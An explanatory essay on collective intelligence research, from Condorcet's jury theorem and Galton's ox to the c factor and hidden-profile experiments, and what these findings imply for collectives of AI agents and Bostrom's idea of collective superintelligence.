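# Collective intelligence research before AI and its bearing on collective superintelligence

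## What collective superintelligence means

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems. Juries, laboratories and firms all have some of it, and how much they have can differ a good deal from what their members' abilities would suggest. Mathematicians began studying the subject in the eighteenth century, and statisticians, psychologists and philosophers followed. They mostly studied groups of people, but today a group can also consist of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text) set to carry out a task, alone or by exchanging messages with other agents. Anyone with enough computers can run thousands of agents at once, so the old question of when a group outdoes its members now applies to them too.

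The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most ambitious version of such a group in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about intellects that greatly exceed those of humans. Chapter 3 distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals. A collective superintelligence is a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" that vastly outperforms "any current cognitive system" in many very general domains.

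### Where the threshold lies

This definition is demanding because "any current cognitive system" includes groups. A firm can design every part of a smartphone, which no single person can do, and a collective superintelligence would have to outperform such firms. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes, in a critique of how people talk about general AI, that Bostrom's comparison includes the combined intellectual capability of all humanity.

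Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups, as AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* correctly notes. His book gives firms, work teams, academic communities and countries as examples of collective intelligence. Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence*, an introduction to a video on the subject, mistakenly lists them as collective superintelligences.

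Bostrom also ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and Bostrom suggests that for this reason alone, present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by a Pleistocene standard. In *Superintelligence 5*, the October 2014 instalment of an online reading group on the book, one participant objected that a threshold is of little use in an argument if it changes over time and differs between single minds and groups. The participant asked why, if something special happens when an AI reaches a given level of intelligence, it wouldn't also happen when an organisation does. Another participant answered that Bostrom cares mainly about the arrival of something other than humanity that can vastly outperform the whole human race, which would make present-day humanity the natural threshold. This answer seems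 right about the book, though it doesn't quantify "vastly".

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives a numerical standard for artificial superintelligence, whether it consists of one system or millions of instances. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A group of that size is comparable to a specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also need less time than the experts, perhaps a tenth as much.

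Even large organisations fall short of superintelligence because they outperform individuals at only some tasks. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It expressly excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do some things no individual can but do other things badly. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, corporations are superhuman at work that splits well among many paid people, and elsewhere range from below human level to the level of a very able human. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* noted that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or drops some other policy that many investors had known for years to be a mistake, which suggests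 that companies can fail to act on what many of their investors know.

### More members or better organisation

Bostrom gives two ways to raise the intelligence of a collective: adding or improving members, and organising them better. Both have happened in human history. The population grew, and language, cities, writing and printing let the same number of people do more together.

Collectives suit tasks that split into parts which members can work on in parallel and check separately. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle, where engineers work on different components, and running a hamburger franchise, where staff run different restaurants. Extra members help much less when a task does not split. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding one fact on the internet quickly. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people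 searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. Members of a collective also have to spend effort communicating, which a single fast mind does not. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. In principle, a single fast mind could make up for having less varied knowledge by trying different approaches one after another.

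Some work cannot be finished sooner by making a group faster or larger. A participant in the same discussion observed that doctors must follow patients for years to learn a drug's long-term effects, no matter how many researchers are involved.

### MegaEarth and its critics

To show how far numbers alone might go, Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth. It has the communication and coordination technology of the real Earth and a million times the population. With about 7 billion people on Earth when Bostrom wrote, that makes 7 quadrillion. Suppose that a scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein appears at least once in every 10 billion people. Earth would then have, on average, fewer than one such person alive at a time, and MegaEarth would have

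7,000,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 700,000,

along with correspondingly huge numbers of slightly lesser talents. New ideas would arrive at a furious pace, Bostrom argues, and the civilisation as a whole would be a collective superintelligence. It would be a loosely integrated one, since its inhabitants would be no cleverer than we are and no better at working together.

The example multiplies the members while holding organisation fixed, and PhilGoetz, a participant in the reading group, criticised it on that point. Athens in the fourth century BC had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals and produced Aristotle. The world now has vastly more composers than eighteenth-century Vienna, with better training, but nobody recognises a thousand Mozarts among them. PhilGoetz also reported counting scientific and technical advances on four lists and finding that significant advances per scientist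 fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. If the number of scientists rose by about the same factor, as the number of journals did, the total number of recognised advances hardly changed.

The proposed explanation was limited attention. If each researcher reads *c* papers a year, there are *cN* readings a year in a field of *N* researchers. A few papers get most of these readings, because people tend to read and cite what others have already cited. The number of widely read researchers therefore grows much more slowly than *N*. On MegaEarth, most of the 700,000 would have almost no readers. PhilGoetz concluded that the bottleneck in science is organisational, and that adding scientists at the present margin achieves roughly nothing.

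The most common reply was that earlier scientists had made the easiest discoveries. A participant who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, gave that field as an example. The early Nobel-winning work involved making the material, laying it on a base, attaching a few wires and taking measurements at low temperature. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking two sheets of graphene with a layer of boron nitride between them, wiring the stack at exact points without a short circuit, and then destroying the base underneath. The same participant asked whether PhilGoetz really believed that science cut back to its size in the 1700s would progress as fast as it does now, which does seem to follow from the claim that the number of scientists hardly matters. Another objection was that a list of landmarks leaves out the many layers of lesser discoveries on which a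 modern landmark rests.

PhilGoetz answered that the attention model explains both how fame is spread among scientists at any one moment and how that changes over time, whereas the exhaustion of easy problems explains only the change. This is a fair point about fame but a weaker one about discovery, since a result that few people read can still be useful to the few who need it. The counts were unpublished, and another participant remarked that every proposed explanation fitted the known facts.

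If easy discoveries run out, MegaEarth's scientists still move far ahead of ours, then slow down as the problems get harder. If attention is the limit, they may barely pull ahead until somebody reorganises how they find and use each other's work. A recent case involving AI agents shows that the second danger, at least, is real. *Superminds Test* (2026) found that MoltBook, a large online society of AI agents, failed to outperform individual leading models on complex reasoning. Most posts there drew no response. MoltBook has many agents but very little organisation, so the result is evidence that numbers alone are not enough. It doesn't show what the same agents could do if they were better organised.

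### Copies instead of people

MegaEarth's inhabitants are people, and each of them has to grow up and go to school. Digital minds would differ from them in ways that bear directly on organisation. Three of these come from a longer list in Bostrom's book, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints:

- **Copying.** Software can fill all the available hardware with exact copies of itself in a short time. A human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned.
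- **Shared goals.** Large human groups lose much of their effort because their members want different things. A "copy clan", Bostrom's name for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid that loss.
- **Shared memory.** A billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases at intervals, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. This requires a common format for memories, and Bostrom did not expect it to work between just any two machine minds.

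A copy clan would coordinate well because its members need not bargain or guard against one another, and they need little explanation of each other's terms. Genewein and colleagues add that a human organisation has layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a few others, whereas an artificial chief executive could talk to every employee. Bostrom's definition of a copy clan includes a common goal, but copying a program does not by itself ensure that two copies with different instructions will pursue the same end.

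Copying a model produces a group with little variety. If the model misreads a clause in a contract, a thousand copies given the same document will mostly misread it the same way. The misreading will win a vote among them by a large majority, and another copy assigned to check the result is likely to approve it. Shared memory can make matters worse, since a false belief that one copy picks up can reach all of them within the hour. The copies also have little to teach each other, because they began with the same knowledge and the same ways of approaching problems. Some randomness in how language models generate text makes their answers differ, but it is a poor substitute for differences in what they have learned.

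Researchers have not settled how much this matters. According to Genewein and colleagues, collective intelligence in human organisations seems to rest mainly on working in parallel and on the diversity that specialisation brings. Copies can work in parallel with little difficulty. They call it "an open research question" whether a uniform group of language models can also gain something like the benefit of diversity, perhaps by giving each a different starting prompt. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues more firmly that groups drive innovation and that diversity among their members protects against error, so AI developers should build varied collectives with good institutions.

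Developers can restore variety by adapting models derived from the same original to different work. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) points out that such models can develop distinct strengths, though coordinating them then takes extra work. Sharing may also become somewhat harder. Genewein and colleagues note that uniform instances can pool even the raw numerical adjustments by which they learn, but dissimilar models cannot count on being able to do this.

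### Aggregation and interaction

Whether variety or easy coordination matters more depends on how the group reaches its answer. Aggregation means combining members' separate judgments by a vote or an average, as when a hundred people guess an object's weight and someone takes the mean. Interaction means that members exchange messages or divide the work before the group answers. A quiz team interacts when its members propose answers, talk each other out of bad ones and settle on the one they find most credible. Many groups do both, as a jury does when it deliberates and then votes.

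Averaging people's guesses and having people work together improve results in different ways. An average improves on a typical guess because random errors tend to cancel out, as AI Impacts explains. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel, so averaging helps less when people copy each other. Members who interact can gain by dividing a job, teaching each other and catching each other's mistakes. Common goals and a common format make it easier to divide work and to teach. To catch a mistake, a group needs at least one member who does not make it, and the others have to listen to that member.

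Researchers studied collective intelligence long before anyone could copy a mind. The Marquis de Condorcet, the statistician Francis Galton and later the journalist James Surowiecki asked when separate judgments combine well. Psychologists studied when small groups working together in person do well, and some of them looked for a c factor, a single statistical measure of a group's ability across many different tasks. The philosopher Pierre Lévy, the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence and the theorists of a "Global Brain" asked whether a whole network of people and machines can itself be called intelligent.

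## Votes and averages of separate judgments

Aggregation is at its simplest when members vote between two options, one of which is correct. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often the majority is then right. His theorem has two assumptions. The voters are competent: each has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of choosing the correct option. They are also independent, so one voter's error makes another voter's error no more likely on the same question. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is then

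P = Σ C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m), summed over every m from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick *m* voters out of *n*, so each term is the probability that exactly *m* of them are right. P rises as the group grows, and approaches 1.

Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. Among three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%, although no voter has improved. The effect reverses when voters are right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

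The theorem also has a version for more than two options. *Jury Theorems*, a survey by Dietrich and Spiekermann, explains that each voter then only has to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. Equal ability also matters, because adding voters who are much less competent than the existing ones can make the majority less accurate, even when every newcomer is right more than half the time.

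### Why the two assumptions conflict

Independence does most of the work. Take the 101 voters again, each right 60% of the time, and suppose that on half of all questions they vote as one, perhaps because they all read the same newspaper. On those questions the group is only as good as one voter. Its overall accuracy is

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79.

More voters can raise the 0.98 to 1 but cannot touch the 0.60, so no number of them lifts the group above 80%.

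A single opinion leader can do even more damage. In one model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter has a fixed chance of copying the leader and otherwise votes independently, with probability p of being right. If the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), a large group still approaches certainty of being right. For voters who are right 60% of the time, that threshold is one in six. Above it, a large group is wrong whenever the leader is wrong, so even thousands of voters do no better than the leader alone.

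Voters can lose independence without ever speaking to each other. Jurors all see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, it misleads them all. Their votes are plausibly independent once we fix the evidence, because the remaining differences come from things private to each juror, such as how well they slept. But *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) showed that, with the evidence fixed, we can't assume the jurors are competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong. If an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer caught on camera, each juror will probably convict. Jurors may well be right more often than not across all trials, but their errors across all trials are correlated. The theorem therefore needs two premises that are plausible under different conditions, independence when we fix the case and competence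 when we average over cases. An observer usually can't tell whether the evidence in a given case is misleading without knowing the right answer.

Dietrich and Spiekermann weaken the competence assumption to repair the theorem. They let voters be worse than chance on some questions, provided that competence a given distance above one half is more common than competence the same distance below it. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty. For example, suppose voters are right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, and 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where the evidence misleads them. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, as before. A very large group gets nearly all of the first kind right and nearly all of the second kind wrong, so accuracy levels off at 75% as groups grow. This seems to describe real groups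 much better than Condorcet's original theorem does.

### Galton's ox

The most famous evidence for collective judgment is an average of guesses made at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton (1907) analysed the contest in *Vox Populi*. He borrowed the roughly 800 tickets and discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, leaving 787. The entrants included butchers and farmers, some of them expert judges of cattle, along with people who presumably relied on hearsay and fancy.

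Galton reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found that the correct figures were 1,208 and 1,197. Galton had miscopied the weight in a draft, and the wrong number was then changed to make the arithmetic consistent. The median was therefore 11 pounds too high, or just under 1%.

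The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the true weight, but Galton gave it only in a later letter. He preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with the contest and used the mean, which is largely why people remember the crowd's guess as exactly right.

The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If their errors were independent and had no common bias, the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by about 62 ÷ √787, or 2.2 pounds. An error of zero was therefore a little lucky, but an error of two or three pounds would have been unremarkable. The guesses may have lacked a common bias partly because of who entered. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that the great majority worked with cattle and estimated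 such weights for a living. Galton (1907), in *Ballot Box*, disagreed, partly because some guesses were so wild, but admitted that he had no facts about the entrants' occupations. The contest is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary voters than Galton hoped.

### The error of a crowd

Why an average does so well follows from a short identity. For any set of guesses,

(crowd's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the guesses,

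where the crowd's guess is the mean and the variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from that mean. Suppose that the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their errors are 20, 10 and 25, whose squares average 375. The mean guess is 105, the guesses lie 25, 5 and 20 away from it, and those squares average 350. The crowd's squared error is 375 − 350 = 25, which matches its actual error of 5.

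The identity is algebraic, so it holds whether or not the guesses are independent. It guarantees that the mean's squared error is no larger than the members' average squared error, but not that the mean beats the best member. One entrant in Plymouth guessed the weight exactly, so the crowd's mean could at best tie. Disagreement helps only when people are wrong in different directions. If the third person guesses 155 instead of 125, the variance rises from 350 to 950, but the average squared error rises more, to 1,175, and the crowd now misses by 15.

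Surowiecki gave four conditions for a crowd to judge well: diversity, independence, decentralisation and aggregation. *Wisdom of crowds*, a 2004 post on kottke.org, explains diversity as many different points of view, independence as opinions not determined by other people, and decentralisation as power not concentrated in one place. The lecture notes *Wisdom of Crowds* describe aggregation as some means of turning private judgments into a collective one. Diversity and decentralisation make people more likely to err in different directions, and independence keeps them from drifting towards the same error. These conditions are useful rules of thumb, but they set no threshold at which a crowd becomes wise.

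Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people's judgments are no longer independent. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. After each round, depending on the question, students saw no one else's answers, the group's average, or everyone's estimates. Seeing the average or the individual estimates made the group's answers much less varied and the students more confident, but did not significantly reduce the group's error.

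This outcome is less bad than the title suggests. By the identity above, if the variance falls and the crowd's error stays about the same, the average individual error must fall too. The students learned something from each other, but the average of their estimates did not become more accurate. The main danger is to an outsider who consults such a group and takes its close agreement as a sign of accuracy, because the truth was more likely to lie near the edge of the range once the estimates had bunched together.

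The experiment's results also depended heavily on the method of averaging. Many students misjudged the order of magnitude, and a few enormous guesses greatly raised the ordinary mean. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the mean of first guesses was 2,644. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives huge ones less influence, was 132. But the geometric mean was too low on all six questions, twice by more than half, because the students tended to guess low and averaging could not remove that shared tendency.

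### Panels of AI models

People who build AI systems often have several language models judge the same item and take a vote, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Error correlation, written *r*, measures whether they do. It is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always wrong on the same questions. A panel of *k* models with average error correlation *r* has

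effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r).

This is the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much as the panel's does. It equals *k* when *r* = 0, but for any *r* above 0 it cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many models the panel has.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their mean error correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors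 were independent.

The vote was of some use, since the average model was right only about 67% of the time and nobody knows in advance which model will be best. But using nine models added little, and on two further sets of sentences the best model was more accurate than the panel. Nothing Kohli tried helped much. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the correlation, and weighting votes by past accuracy barely changed the result. Mixing models from different companies also did little, as each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

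Kohli estimated that panels of people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same material, about twice as many as the models. The comparison may favour the human panels, because the right answer to each item was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten answers at a time from those same annotators. If the models all gave a defensible answer to an ambiguous sentence but most annotators chose another, the models were all marked wrong. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones could behave differently.

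The evidence suggests that better models will not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. But such mistakes would have to be very common to explain the whole pattern.

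The problem persists in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A majority vote got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The panel's weak models cannot explain the shortfall, because the 15 models averaged about 75%, and by Condorcet's formula, 15 independent voters of that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

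Voting helps even less when all the answers come from one model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. When they asked one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, it made almost the same errors each time, and a vote among three such answers was hardly more accurate than a single answer. This supports, at least for yes-or-no judgments, the worry that copies of a digital mind would vote together for the same wrong answers.

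Li and Hai also derived how much error remains in an infinitely large panel. They treat each model's judgment as a hidden score, part of which all the models share. If each model is right with probability *p* and the hidden scores have correlation *ρ*, the remaining error is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For open models from different families they measured an average *ρ* of about 0.6. (Correlations between hidden scores run higher than correlations between the errors themselves, so this is not comparable with Kohli's 0.391.) If each model is right 80% of the time, the formula gives an error of about 14%. An endless supply of such models would remove less than a third of a single model's errors.

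### A panel that beat its best member

A vote can help even when the judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, used a panel of 21 judges to check labels on 12,726 artificial product listings. Each judge decided whether a listing supported a claim, for instance that a laptop stand is silver. The judges were made from seven models with three different prompts each. Their error correlation was 0.36, so they had only about 2.6 effective votes. The majority was still right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Variety among models helped more than variety among prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

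The size of the lead is doubtful. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 88.9% of the reference labels without human review because the panel's majority agreed with them. The majority was therefore always scored as correct on those items, while a single judge could be scored as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these labels found 12 mistakes. Correcting for such mistakes would take about two points off the panel's score and could move the best judge's score either way. The panel probably still helped, but by less than three points.

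This result is possible because effective votes describe how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, while a majority vote depends only on whether that share passes one half. The two imaginary groups from earlier show the difference. The 101 voters who vote as one on half of all questions have an error correlation of 0.5 and about 2 effective votes, and their majority is right 79% of the time. The 101 voters who face misleading evidence on a quarter of questions have an error correlation of 0.125 and about 7.5 effective votes, but their majority is right 75% of the time. A low number of effective votes is a good sign that extra judges will add little, but someone has to test the panel on questions with known answers to find out how accurate it is and whether it will beat its best member.

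### What a vote cannot do

In the Colombian study, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so 15 people guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore read too much into the figure when they conclude that the collective "knows" the answer but cannot find it by voting. A right answer somewhere in the group is of little use unless the group can recognise it.

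On the other five questions no model chose the right option, so no way of counting or weighting the votes could have produced it. A vote can only choose among answers that members have already given, whereas an average of numbers can land on a value that nobody guessed, as 105 did in the example above. This is a small handicap with four printed options, but it matters far more when the task is to prove a theorem or design an engine, because each member may have only part of the solution, leaving no complete answer to vote for.

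## Experiments on small groups that work together

Group members who talk can combine their partial solutions, but they can also talk each other out of a right answer. Psychologists long assumed that a group's performance depends on the task, so a team good at negotiating might be poor at solving puzzles. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) tested whether some groups are better than others at almost every task.

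People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues borrowed the method from this research on individuals to look for a similar factor in groups, the c factor. They tested 699 people in 192 groups. In Study 1, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They thought of uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles, agreed on a moral judgment, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed a difficult text against the clock. Each group then played checkers against a computer. Study 2 used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

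### From task scores to a c factor

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tasks. Five tasks give ten pairs, and in Study 1 the average correlation was 0.28, so groups that did well on one task tended, fairly weakly, to do well on the others. The analysis then finds the weighted sum of the task scores that accounts for as much of the variation between groups as possible. A group's value on this sum is its c score. If every pair of *k* tasks had the same correlation *r*, the first factor would account for a share of the variance equal to

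(1 + (k − 1) r) / k = (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5 = 0.42.

In Study 1, the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the second for 18%. In Study 2, the shares were 44% and 20%. If the five tasks were unrelated, each factor would account for 20%, so 43% is less impressive than it sounds. It adds little beyond the average correlation of 0.28 between tasks.

The c score predicted how well groups played checkers with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the intelligence of the most intelligent member. These figures are imprecise, since a correlation of 0.52 in 40 groups is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.7. The typing task alone predicted checkers with a correlation of 0.44, so combining all five tasks added only a little.

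Across both studies, c correlated weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the highest individual score (0.19). It correlated more strongly with social sensitivity (0.26), which the researchers measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Among the groups that wore badges recording speech, those in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores (the correlation with unevenness of turn-taking was −0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), largely because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

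All of these results compare groups with one another. If discussion wasted so much time that every group lost ten points on every task, the correlations and c would stay the same. A group with a high c score might therefore do worse than its best member working alone. To find out, researchers have to give the same task to groups and individuals and compare their scores.

### The dispute over c

Credé and Howardson reanalysed six early samples in 2017 and objected that the factor is too weakly related to some of the tasks to be called "general". They also argued that differences in effort and ability among members may have inflated the correlations. For instance, a group that doesn't try will do badly on everything, which makes the tasks correlate even if working together has nothing to do with it. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that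 Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence on the first point and that the data did not support the second, but agreed that the measures need improvement.

The first objection has some merit. In Study 1, the c score correlated at 0.86 with the group's puzzle score but at only 0.38 with its brainstorming score. The c score therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in brainstorming scores, even though brainstorming was one of the tasks used to calculate it.

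Bates and Gupta (2017) offered a simpler explanation, that groups perform well because their members are intelligent. In three studies with 312 participants, individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, and none of the three social predictors mattered. Their tasks were closer to ordinary IQ tests, where one able member can often find the answer and show the others why it is right. This could explain part of the conflict with Woolley's results, but not all of it, because Woolley's groups also solved IQ-style puzzles and their scores correlated at only 0.19 with their members' average intelligence.

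*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides the largest body of evidence for c, pooling 22 studies with 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and the way a group collaborated predicted that factor best. Individual skill came second, ahead of the group's composition, so these results give members' ability a larger role than the 2010 paper did. However, *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies came from Riedl and Kim's own team, and that about half were unpublished.

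Results seem to depend heavily on who runs the study. An earlier review led by Rowe, covering research up to late 2019, found that every attempt to reproduce c by researchers outside Woolley's circle had failed partly or wholly, while every attempt within it had succeeded. The average correlation between c and later group tasks was 0.26, half the figure from Study 1, and all but one of the samples behind that average came from Woolley and her collaborators. In the few samples that measured average IQ, its correlation was even lower, at 0.06. But three older meta-analyses, which covered far more groups, found a correlation of about 0.28 between members' average IQ and group performance. On these numbers, a group test predicts group performance about as well as testing the members separately.

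Other researchers accept that groups differ in ability but doubt that one number can describe this ability. Rowe and colleagues tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one, though that is a very small sample for such a comparison. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports that an analysis by Graf-Drasch and others found Woolley's single factor only for tasks with a clear method and one correct answer.

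Woolley and her colleagues have also moved towards a more detailed model. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) divides collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning, with a general factor above them. This model fitted best in established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. The paper reports the same numbers of studies, people and groups as the 2021 meta-analysis, so it looks like a new analysis of the same data and shouldn't count as a further replication.

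Some groups probably work together better than others, and that advantage probably carries over between similar tasks. The claim that c matters more than the members' ability is much less certain.

### Hidden profiles

Other researchers have studied why discussion fails. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave each member of a group of students only part of the information about candidates for student president, then had the group choose between them. This kind of problem is now called a hidden profile. The facts that all members share favour a wrong answer, and the facts that reveal the right one are split among them. Groups tend to spend their time discussing what everyone already knows, so the decisive facts may never come up.

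Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four members must choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill offers only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each member has one further fact:

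- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill, which still has a driveway, is the right choice. No member can work this out alone, and each has good reason to favour one of the other towns.

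Li and colleagues gave three such problems to groups of people. Before discussion, 12.5% of answers were right, and afterwards 38.5% were. When people had all the facts from the start, they were right 60.4% of the time without any discussion. Discussion therefore closed only about half of the gap between people who had some of the facts and people who had all of them. Groups of agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, went from 0.8% before discussion to 23.3% afterwards, compared with 73.3% when each agent had all the facts.

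On a larger set of 65 problems, groups built from 15 different models averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with complete information. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups. Larger groups also did worse. Discussion added 35 percentage points with three agents but less than one with seven, although each group size was tested on a different, small set of problems.

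The agents' main difficulty was sharing what they knew. On 18 of the problems, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time. When the experimenters attached everything each agent knew to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%, so the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. A simple procedure raised accuracy to 80.0% without telling the agents that they had different information. In each of two rounds before the vote, every agent had to state one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

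### Comparing groups at equal cost

A group of four agents that exchange messages uses far more computing than one agent, and extra computing often improves answers by itself. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing each group with as many independent agents as would use the same number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time). If a group uses 60,000 tokens on a problem and a lone agent uses 10,000 on average, the group is compared with six independent agents.

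The group then faces three tests of increasing difficulty. It has to beat one agent, then a majority vote of the independent agents, then their pass@n. This is the probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With *p* = 0.3 and four attempts, pass@n is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. When problems vary in difficulty, the researchers average pass@n across them.

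No method of choosing among independent answers can beat pass@n, because when every answer is wrong, neither a vote nor an expert judge who reads all the reasoning can choose a right one. A group that scores above pass@n must therefore have found right answers through what its members told each other. The test is strict, especially for multiple-choice questions, because pass@n counts a right answer even if nobody could have identified it as right.

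He and colleagues ran these tests with four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives some of their results.

| Task and way of working | Group accuracy | Independent agents for the same tokens | Their pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profiles, shared message board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% |
| Hidden profiles, two rounds of debate | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
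| Hidden profiles, three rounds of debate with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% |
| Hidden profiles, forwarding facts | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |
| Science questions, shared message board | 90.9% | 4.2 | 94.8% |
| Science questions, two rounds of debate | 89.9% | 4.2 | 94.8% |
| Large document collection, designed division of reading | 93.0% | 4.6 | 17.1% |

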